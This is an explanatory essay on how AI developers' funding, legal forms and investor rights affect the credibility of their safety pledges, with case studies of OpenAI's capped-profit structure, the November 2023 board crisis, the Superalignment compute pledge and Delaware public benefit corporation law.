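# How an AI developer's capital structure affects the credibility of its safety commitments

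## How funding gives outsiders a say over an AI developer's safety commitments

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make public promises about how they will handle the dangers of those systems. They also need a great deal of money. A company's capital structure is the mix of shares, debt, donations and long-term purchase commitments that finances it, along with the rights attached to each. Most funders expect a return, often by a certain date, and some also gain a vote, a board seat or a veto.

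Scholars disagree about how this affects safety commitments. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic, which each have a different legal form, and concluded that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that the people appointed to guard a company's mission may do too little, but add that they may also do too much and wreck both the company and its mission.

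Anthropic has made public safety pledges about testing, pausing development and publishing its goals. For testing, it has accepted embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, counts this among the few things Anthropic will do without waiting for its rivals. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and instead promised to publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set goals that it grades itself against. The critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the two versions.

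Some of these promises require much more sacrifice than others. A roadmap takes some staff time, while a pause can mean giving up a product launch. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that a developer gains a clear economic advantage from time in the market with the best model, and that more time for testing gives its researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. If a developer keeps a pledge only when doing so requires little sacrifice, outsiders can't tell what it will do when a model is both dangerous and lucrative. A pledge is credible when they have reason to expect the developer to keep it even then.

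### How money becomes influence

Venture capitalists invest other people's money in young companies, usually through preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares in a sale or liquidation. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, they often take board seats and stay close to management. They also count on one or two enormous successes to cover the losses from many failures, which gives them a reason to urge risky strategies. As the chapter describes it, preferred stockholders elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That director cannot order a release alone, but sees the accounts and is present when the board discusses a delay.

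Shareholders also vote on directors, mergers and changes to the charter (a company's founding legal document). Preferred stock commonly carries vetoes as well, such as over a sale of the company or over new shares that would rank ahead of the old ones. Although these vetoes aren't written to address safety, they matter when a developer has to raise money quickly to survive a delay and needs its existing investors' consent. Anthropic's stockholders can go further and, by a large enough majority, abolish the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of financially disinterested trustees that elects most of the company's directors. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and expect it to restrain the trustees even if nobody ever uses it.

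Investors can pay in stages, holding back part of the money until the company reaches a milestone, or they can make the investment convert into another form, such as debt, if the company fails to meet a condition. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in 2024 would turn into debt if the company failed to free its for-profit arm from its nonprofit's control within about two years. Although the condition did not address OpenAI's safety pledges, it concerned who would be in charge of keeping them.

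People who have not invested yet have influence too, because a developer that loses money must keep selling shares. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". No contract gave those prospective investors any right over OpenAI; they could simply decline to buy. (One may doubt that they were so fussy. OpenAI's structure then capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and Professor Dorff, a corporate-law scholar at UCLA, told Engadget that blaming such a cap for a shortage of investment "seems rich to me".)

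A venture fund normally lasts about ten years, after which its managers have to return the money to its investors. A fund that opened in 2021 and bought into a developer in 2024 has about seven years to find a buyer for its shares or see the company go public. As that deadline approaches, a three-month delay hurts the fund more, so its director on the developer's board may give different advice even if nobody has changed their mind about AI risk.

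Lenders usually have no vote, but a developer owes them interest whether or not its model is on sale. Hart and Zingales (2017) remark in a footnote to *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a founder who wants future managers to pursue profit can have the company borrow heavily. Long-term orders for computing power have much the same effect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's orders at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of cash on hand. A supplier can also be an owner. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI and ran the servers OpenAI depended on.

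Employees may be the most powerful of these groups. Much of their pay comes in shares, which they can turn into cash only when the company arranges a sale or goes public. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors began to pull back from a planned purchase of employees' shares. By Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed itself. The sale went ahead in February 2024, when staff sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot replace.

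The employees' leverage is much harder to dispute than their motives, and the chapter describes its account of those motives as speculation. They might have acted out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had not persuaded them.

### When a developer keeps its word

One inequality shows where each of these pressures bears. A developer keeps a pledge when

C < p × L + V

C is the cost of keeping the safety pledge, in lost sales, lost ground to rivals and worse terms from investors. The probability that somebody detects a breach and acts on it is p, and L is what the developer then loses, so the expected penalty is p × L. V is the amount of money the people in control would give up to keep the pledge for its own sake. A shortage of cash raises C. If the only people entitled to sue are investors who profit from the breach, p is low. A change of control, meaning a transaction after which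 someone else can decide who runs the company, replaces the people whose valuation determines V.

An invented example shows how much can depend on C alone. Two developers, Ash and Birch, have each promised to finish certain safety tests before releasing a new model, and both sets of tests overrun by three months. Each company loses $300 million a month until the model is on sale and will lose $200 million a month afterwards, so the three-month delay costs each $300 million in income. If either broke its promise, customers would have an even chance of finding out and withdrawing $400 million of business, an expected penalty of $200 million. The founders of each company would also give up $200 million to keep their word. The right-hand side is therefore $400 million for both.

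Ash has $6 billion in the bank. It waits, because $300 million is less than $400 million.

Birch has $600 million, which will run out a month before the tests end. After a launch, it could raise $1 billion by selling new shares at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money, which would give the buyers one-eleventh of the company. Investors who buy before the launch will accept a valuation of only $5 billion, so they would get one-sixth for the same amount. If the company is worth $11 billion once the model is out, raising the money early costs the existing owners about $830 million. This brings Birch's total cost of waiting to about $1.13 billion, and it releases the model untested. Its founders made the same promise as Ash's and care about it just as much, but they would have had to value keeping it at more than $930 million to wait.

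A developer that can afford three months without sales may still refuse to pause because it would fall three months behind its competitors. Anthropic is much closer to Ash than to Birch, yet Mowshowitz reads its filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

### The forms of ownership

| Form | What defines it | Who can press on a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | It has no owners and may not distribute a surplus | Donors, by ceasing to give |
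| Capped-profit company | Investors' returns stop at a multiple of what they put in, and the excess goes to a nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019 to 2025) | Investors, until they reach the cap |
| Nonprofit-controlled company | A nonprofit appoints the directors of a business that has outside investors | Prospective investors, and staff who hold shares |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Directors must balance shareholders' money, the people affected and a public purpose named in the charter | Shareholders, as in any company |
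| Venture-funded company | Private funds finance it and must eventually sell their shares | Funds nearing their end date, and prospective investors |
| Listed company | The public can buy its shares on an exchange | Shareholders, through votes, sales and takeover bids |
| Self-funded developer | Its owner pays, out of private wealth or another business | The owner |
| Founder-controlled company | Founders hold enough votes to prevail on ordinary matters, whatever their share of the profits | The founders |

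A developer can fit several rows at once, because some describe a legal form, others a source of money and others a distribution of votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a PBC that has applied to list on Nasdaq. One special share gives its co-founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. It is therefore usually more useful to ask who can remove a developer's directors and when its money runs out than to ask whether "PBCs" or "listed companies" keep their promises.

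### What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation and requires it to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Under section 365, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

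The section doesn't rank or weight the three. Directors satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that at least some sensible person could endorse. A board can meet that test whether it delays a model for safety or releases it for revenue. The form therefore protects directors who want to keep a costly pledge but doesn't bind those who don't. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that even this protection adds little, since American courts already defer to the business judgment of ordinary boards. A vague purpose constrains directors even less. Professor Dammann of the University of Texas told Engadget that directors committed to a very broad version of the public good can defend any decision.

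Members of the public cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under Section 365, a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors a duty to that person. Under Section 367, only stockholders who own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together, can sue to enforce the requirement. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

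That last clause matters for a large developer. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, before any listing, so a two per cent holding would be worth $19.3 billion. If the company were listed, a holding about one ten-thousandth as large would be enough to sue. Suing would still be hard. The plaintiffs would have to be investors who want the company to earn less, and they would face section 365's test, which is lenient towards directors, and the usual conditions for a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status as Welcoming* (2020) explains that a charter can also rule out money damages against directors, leaving a court order as the remedy.

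Giving up PBC status has become easier. Until House Bill 341 became law on 16 July 2020, a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to delete its public benefit from its charter or merge into an ordinary corporation. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) put the new threshold at a majority of outstanding shares, so an abstention counts as a vote against. A charter can set a higher threshold. According to Goodwin, the rule was changed partly because companies feared it would put off investors who worried about how they would eventually sell. Investors' wishes therefore helped weaken this legal protection before most of today's AI developers had adopted it.

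The 2020 rules are still in force. Section 363, which used to contain the two-thirds vote, now only bans mergers between PBCs and certain nonprofits, and the notes in the Delaware Code show no later change to sections 362, 363, 365 or 367. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026) amended the general corporation law again, with effect from 1 August 2026, but it changed only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Section 242 governs charter amendments in general, but the revision clarifies how voting rules apply to matters such as the number of authorised shares and does not change the PBC vote.

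So the statute supplies a default, and a weak one. Any firmer protection has to come from a company's own charter and shareholder agreements.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales argue that control tends to pass to people who care less, which they call "amoral drift". This matters if the law leaves so much to the people in control. Amoral drift is one explanation of mission drift, an organisation's lasting move away from its stated purpose, usually towards revenue.

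In their model, a company can act "clean" or "dirty". In their numerical example, the clean company earns $100 and does no damage, while the dirty one earns $150 and does $60 of damage to people outside it. Clean is better for society, with a net gain of $100 rather than $90. Shareholders put weight on damage to others only when they feel responsible for the decision. Each shareholder's weight, λ, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as on their own money). A shareholder who votes on the decision compares $100 with $150 − $60λ and chooses clean if λ is above 5/6. In the earlier inequality, the cost of good conduct is $50, the penalty for bad conduct is zero, and V is $60λ.

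Suppose the company's shares are worth $100 in total because investors expect it to stay clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for them, whether or not the bid succeeds, and announces that anyone who holds out will get $110 if it does succeed (only the bid prices are invented). A small shareholder knows that their decision won't determine the outcome, and so feels no responsibility for it. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold at the $120 price can buy back at the $100 price. If it succeeds, they have sold at the $120 price instead of the $110 price. Selling is better either way, even for shareholders who would have voted against the bidder's plans. The bidder then turns the company dirty and makes a $30 profit.

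There is no matching financial incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up. A public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once clean.

Hart and Zingales think the drift may be weaker than it once was. Delaware courts have made two-price offers of this kind very hard to carry out, and companies' takeover defences in effect force a bidder to win a vote first, in which shareholders' scruples count again. They attribute what remains of the drift largely to directors and fund managers who wrongly believe that they must maximise share value. They also consider how a founder could keep a company clean: special voting shares, a mission written into the charter, a board that picks its own successors, or a charitable foundation as a large shareholder. They were sceptical of the benefit corporation because courts rarely second-guess a board.

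Private AI developers have no crowd of small shareholders for a bidder to exploit, so the argument needs a different mechanism. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate-law scholar at Harvard, proposed one in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, an essay published weeks after the OpenAI board's reversal. As Matteo Gatti explains in a 2024 review for Jotwell, investors had no formal say over OpenAI's nonprofit, but Microsoft could offer to hire Altman and his colleagues. It could thereby acquire most of what made the company valuable without paying its shareholders or taking on its constraints. Better drafting would not have solved this problem, because a company that really did bind itself against profit would attract less capital than rivals that left the matter vague, and those rivals would grow.

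Tallarita concludes that boards should keep experimenting but that only governments can control the most serious risks. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports his reason, which is that once an AI system has become uncontrollable, it is too late for a board to act.

The OpenAI episode fits this account, but it is only one case, and Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from it. The directors valued the mission highly and acted on it, apparently in part for reasons of safety. They nearly wiped out the investors, and several of the researchers best known for caution later left to start competing ventures. OpenAI may well have ended up less safe. On this reading, the problem was that the board had the formal power to act but no control over the people it needed afterwards.

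### The reply from influence

Those who run AI developers have a good argument for taking investors' money, which is that a developer without capital has no influence on safety. It cannot train the most advanced models, so it cannot study their dangers at first hand or show rivals that a safeguard is affordable. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's leaders reasoned similarly in 2019, when they concluded that donations could never pay for frontier models and created the capped-profit company. Even if investors' money weakens a safety pledge somewhat, a company that refuses it may keep its pledge in full but lose its influence on how other developers treat safety.

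Hart and Zingales reach the same difficulty through theory. They first show that competition does not necessarily drive out good conduct. Let c₁ be the unit cost of dirty production, c₂ the higher unit cost of clean production, Q the quantity and p the market price. When the price covers both costs, a company that chooses clean production gives up (c₂ − c₁)Q in profit. When the price falls below c₂, a clean company does better to close, and it gives up only (p − c₁)Q, which is smaller. Shareholders should then be more willing to vote for the clean option, but that option now means leaving the market. If there are only two companies, the one that leaves loses all its customers to the other, which may do more damage than the first would have done. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway, and leave the question open.

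For AI, the answer depends on whether a rival would replace a developer that withdraws, whether that rival would be less careful, and whether competitors copy a cautious leader or just overtake it. These facts are hard to establish. The reply is strongest where the withdrawing developer would have set a standard that others followed. It is much weaker where all the leading developers already behave alike, because one developer's exit then changes little.

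It also makes safety commitments less credible. The people in control may come to believe that keeping their company at the frontier itself contributes to safety. Conscience and financial interest would then both favour release over a costly pause, so V would shrink or turn negative, and the inequality would fail even for completely sincere founders. Outsiders cannot easily tell such founders from cynical ones, since both would break the same promises at the same times and give the same explanation.

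A developer can make its safety promise conditional on what rivals do. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Such a pledge is fairly easy to believe, since a developer loses much less by stopping when its competitors stop too. But no investor, trustee or founder at a single company can bring about an enforceable agreement among competitors.

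## OpenAI as a capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. They saw it as an advantage that their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Within a few years they needed far more money than they had planned for. The most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote in a comment TechCrunch quoted at the time that there was no way to stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment".

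Because a nonprofit has no shares to sell, OpenAI set up a partnership in March 2019, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. It moved most of its staff, about 100 people, into the partnership, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors had to sign an agreement that the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

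OpenAI also repeated a promise from its Charter. It said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety suffered.

### How the cap worked

The cap limited each investor's total return to a multiple of their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The multiple for the first round was 100, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake came to be worth $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If it came to be worth $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

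Below the cap, the investor's incentives are the same as in any other company. Suppose a rushed launch would raise the value of that $10 million stake from $200 million to $250 million. The investor gains the full $50 million, as they would without a cap, and has just as much reason to object to a delay for safety tests. The investor stops caring about further increases in value only when the stake has passed $1 billion.

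The cap does more to discourage long shots. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to make the stake worth $90 million, while a reckless one has a 1% chance of making it worth $10 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $100 million on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, the best outcome pays the investor only $1 billion, so the reckless plan is worth $10 million on average and the investor prefers the cautious one. Since venture capitalists count on a few enormous successes, the cap was a real safeguard, at least in theory.

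Critics thought that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment was far too generous to matter. TechCrunch suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times would have attracted investors too. OpenAI replied that the first investors were taking large risks, and that if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), it would create vastly more wealth than it owed them. The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

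The cap on investors' returns turned out to be easier to reach than it looked. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* describes a court exhibit that lists early investors, including the university, which invested $20 million and had a "target redemption" of $2 billion. That figure is probably the cap, since it is exactly 100 times the investment, though The Next Web takes it to be the stake's current value. If an investor had bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, for example, they would have reached 100 times their money at the $300 billion valuation of early 2025, or somewhat later allowing for dilution from new share issues.

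### What OpenAI changed and did not disclose

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later investors to accept a lower multiple. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in the "single digits", apparently referring to new investments. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. OpenAI did not publish the multiples for later rounds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the size of the cap as "not transparent".

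Some of the missing terms became public in court. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. GeekWire reported testimony about a January 2023 memo from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to Microsoft's board. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, about seven times the investment. A footnote raised that figure by 20% a year from 2025, and four such increases would roughly double it, to $191 billion.

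A profit cap that rises by 20% a year is a much weaker promise than a fixed one. An investor who has reached the cap still gains from the next year's growth, and the nonprofit gets only the growth above 20%. Investors at the cap would therefore regain the financial interest in an early launch that a fixed cap should remove.

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI also affected what the nonprofit's board could do. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would refuse to license anything if doing so went against its mission. An unpublished 2023 agreement defined AGI in financial terms. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could earn the earliest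 investors, including Microsoft, the maximum they were entitled to, about $100 billion. (The figures from court are close to this, since Microsoft's $92 billion and 100 times the $133 million from the five other investors whom The Next Web names come to $105 billion.) Under that definition, the board could not cut Microsoft off from a very capable and very dangerous system unless the system could also earn the investors that maximum.

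Microsoft's investment may also have undermined OpenAI's promise to merge. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on notes by Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had put that promise at the top of a list of safety demands in 2019, and Altman had agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud; Altman does not remember this. The provision meant that OpenAI could keep its promise only if Microsoft, its largest investor, agreed. OpenAI never had to act on the promise, so nobody knows whether Microsoft would have objected.

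### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board could legally dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. The partnership existed to serve the OpenAI Charter, and the directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits. Most of them were independent and held no equity in OpenAI.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, used this power to remove Altman as chief executive and from the board, and to remove Brockman as chairman. They said they removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.

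Over the weekend the board discussed bringing Altman back. Employees had a large sum at stake in the planned sale of their shares to Thrive Capital and others at a valuation of about $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the deal, then in its final stages, "hangs in the balance". The buyers planned to spend as much as $1 billion, or possibly more. If $1 billion had all gone to OpenAI's 770 or so employees, they would have averaged $1.3 million each.

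On Sunday the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and resigned. Venture investors were pressing for the same thing, and some were considering a lawsuit, according to *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023). They had more to lose than Microsoft, whose shares closed at a record high that day. If the staff moved to Microsoft, Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive would hold stakes in a company with few employees. Shear, the new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

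By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the next board. In messages that later became court exhibits, Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with" an arrangement that gave a seat to Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. GeekWire reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied by asking for Summers' phone number. Nadella also objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following year. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Late on Tuesday night OpenAI announced Altman's return. The share sale was soon "back on track", according to The Information.

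In November 2023, Microsoft, the venture funds and the employees together forced the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman within five days, though no contract gave them the power to overrule it. The profit cap did not protect the board, because everyone involved still had a strong interest in more profit.

The episode's implications for safety pledges are less clear. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI released only that summary, and Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that the investigation produced no written report. Outsiders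 therefore cannot check how WilmerHale distinguished the breakdown of trust from concerns about safety.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model (summarised in Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the incident among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether this was true (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in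 $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

A board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't supervise safety reviews, so a lack of candour was a reasonable ground for dismissal. But the directors were not trying to stop a release or enforce a particular pledge, and they gave the staff almost no explanation. Employees who rebelled against an unexplained dismissal might have accepted a three-month release delay supported by published test results. The events of November 2023 are good evidence that investors and staff could defeat the board, but weak evidence that they would have done so to get a dangerous model released.

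### Money with a deadline

Until then, OpenAI's investors had relied on informal pressure. In the next two funding rounds they put their demands into the terms.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt if the company did not restructure within about two years. That December it announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank committed $30 billion (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). SoftBank set an earlier deadline, requiring a new structure by the end of 2025 (Sullivan, *OpenAI Transitions to a Public Benefit Company*).

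Those sums and dates are fairly well established, but the consequences of missing the deadlines are less clear because the contracts are private. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in the two rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest. Subtracting the other round's $6.6 billion leaves $20 billion for the SoftBank round, which is less than SoftBank alone had committed. On those figures, a missed deadline would have shrunk the SoftBank round rather than cancelled it. GeekWire, working from court documents, describes a stricter arrangement in which the financing could not proceed at all without the restructuring.

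SoftBank's deadline weakened OpenAI's bargaining position, including with Microsoft. OpenAI had to restructure to get SoftBank's money, and it needed Microsoft's consent to do so. Microsoft had no vote and no seat on the board, but its 2019 agreement gave it a right to approve "Major Decisions", and one of its executives testified that these included turning the business into a public benefit corporation.

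Reports differ on what the investors wanted most. Engadget and Obsolete describe a demand to end the nonprofit's control, while Sullivan describes a demand to end the cap. The outcome suggests that they cared more about the cap. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the recapitalization that October removed the cap. SoftBank's round went ahead. Investors had also seen the nonprofit's board fire Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days, and may have considered its continued control a minor concession.

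In a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman attributed the change to competition, writing that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". *Obsolete* argues that this makes little sense because, if OpenAI no longer expects trillion-dollar profits, the cap would never bind and investors would have no reason to fight it.

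That objection holds for a cap of 100 times but is weaker for the single-digit caps that Altman had described for newer investors. If SoftBank had bought in at a valuation of $300 billion with a cap of five times its money (an invented figure), it would have reached the cap at $1.5 trillion, a valuation that a large technology company can reach without a monopoly on AGI. A new investor could therefore dislike the cap even if Altman was right about competition. His argument does not justify also releasing the early investors, who had agreed to a cap of 100 times their money.

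### The computing power promised for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, thought even this was too little to justify going ahead, but the pledge was unusually specific, since most safety pledges don't include a number.

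The team never got the promised computing power, according to half a dozen people cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips used to train and run models. The *New Yorker* later estimated that the team received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI folded the team into its other research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Altman acknowledged the criticism, saying "we have a lot more to do", but OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz about the missing computing power.

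OpenAI could partly defend itself by pointing to the wording of its announcement, which measured the 20% against the computing power it had already secured and spread it over four years. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023. On the most lenient reading, it promised the team 20 units in total, or five a year. If its supply tripled to 300 units, five units would be 1.7% of the total, which is within the *New Yorker*'s range. But this reading doesn't explain why OpenAI kept refusing the team's requests, and few people who heard "20%" in 2023 would have expected less than 2%.

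Demand for OpenAI's products is a more likely cause of this failure than the funding deadlines. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, needed the same scarce chips as the Superalignment team, so any chip the team received could have served paying customers instead. All of OpenAI's computing power came from Microsoft, which was also short of it. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had taken machines away from its own AI teams. The funding deadlines cannot have caused the failure, because investors set them in the October 2024 round, five months after OpenAI disbanded the team.

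OpenAI also risked little by breaking the pledge. It did not publish how it divided its computing power, and no outsider had a right to that information, so the probability of detection, p in the earlier inequality, was low. The breach became known because employees left ten months after the promise, and losing them was the main penalty.

### A safeguard that depends on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. It defines capability levels and the safeguards a model must have at each level before OpenAI releases it. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

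OpenAI attached conditions to any such adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI appears not to have announced an adjustment before the recapitalization six months later.

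The promise to acknowledge an adjustment is useful, since the computing pledge lapsed without any announcement. A pledge that allows for reckless rivals is also easier to believe than one that ignores them, because it is easier to keep. But the least careful leading developer can now lower the standard for OpenAI. OpenAI also judges whether its own adjustment adds to the risk, and a company that wants to release a model will find it easy to argue that a slightly safer version of something already on sale does no extra harm. If several developers reason this way in turn, each can stay slightly safer than the one before it while all of them become less safe.

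### Investors or competitors

Competition explains the clause better than investor pressure does, although OpenAI revised the framework about two weeks after it announced SoftBank's investment. Nothing in the clause concerns investors, and a developer funded entirely by its founder would have the same reason to want it.

The merger promise, by contrast, was meant to address competition, and by Amodei's account an investor's contract took away OpenAI's freedom to keep it. This is the clearest case at OpenAI of financing terms weakening a safety pledge, although the evidence is mainly one participant's notes. A Microsoft executive confirmed under oath that Microsoft had the right to approve major decisions, which makes the account more plausible.

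The computing pledge and the release in India are harder to classify, and neither required a request from an investor. Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing while trying to win search customers from Google, so it acted as an investor, a business partner and a competitor at once. OpenAI needed chips for ChatGPT both to stay ahead of rivals and to earn the revenue that would support its next valuation.

Competition also helps to explain why investors had so much power. If no other company had been building similar systems, OpenAI could have trained its models more slowly on less money, and turned down terms it disliked. Because rivals were spending billions, OpenAI had to raise billions too, and investors who could supply that much could attach conditions. OpenAI's dependence on these investors was enough to cause amoral drift, even if none of them were hostile to safety.

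At the Musk trial, Campbell had just criticised OpenAI's record when the company's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the developer Musk founded. Musk had far more control over xAI than any single investor had over OpenAI, so the comparison counts against blaming investors for every weakness in a developer's approach to safety.

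## OpenAI as a public benefit corporation under nonprofit control, from 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion.

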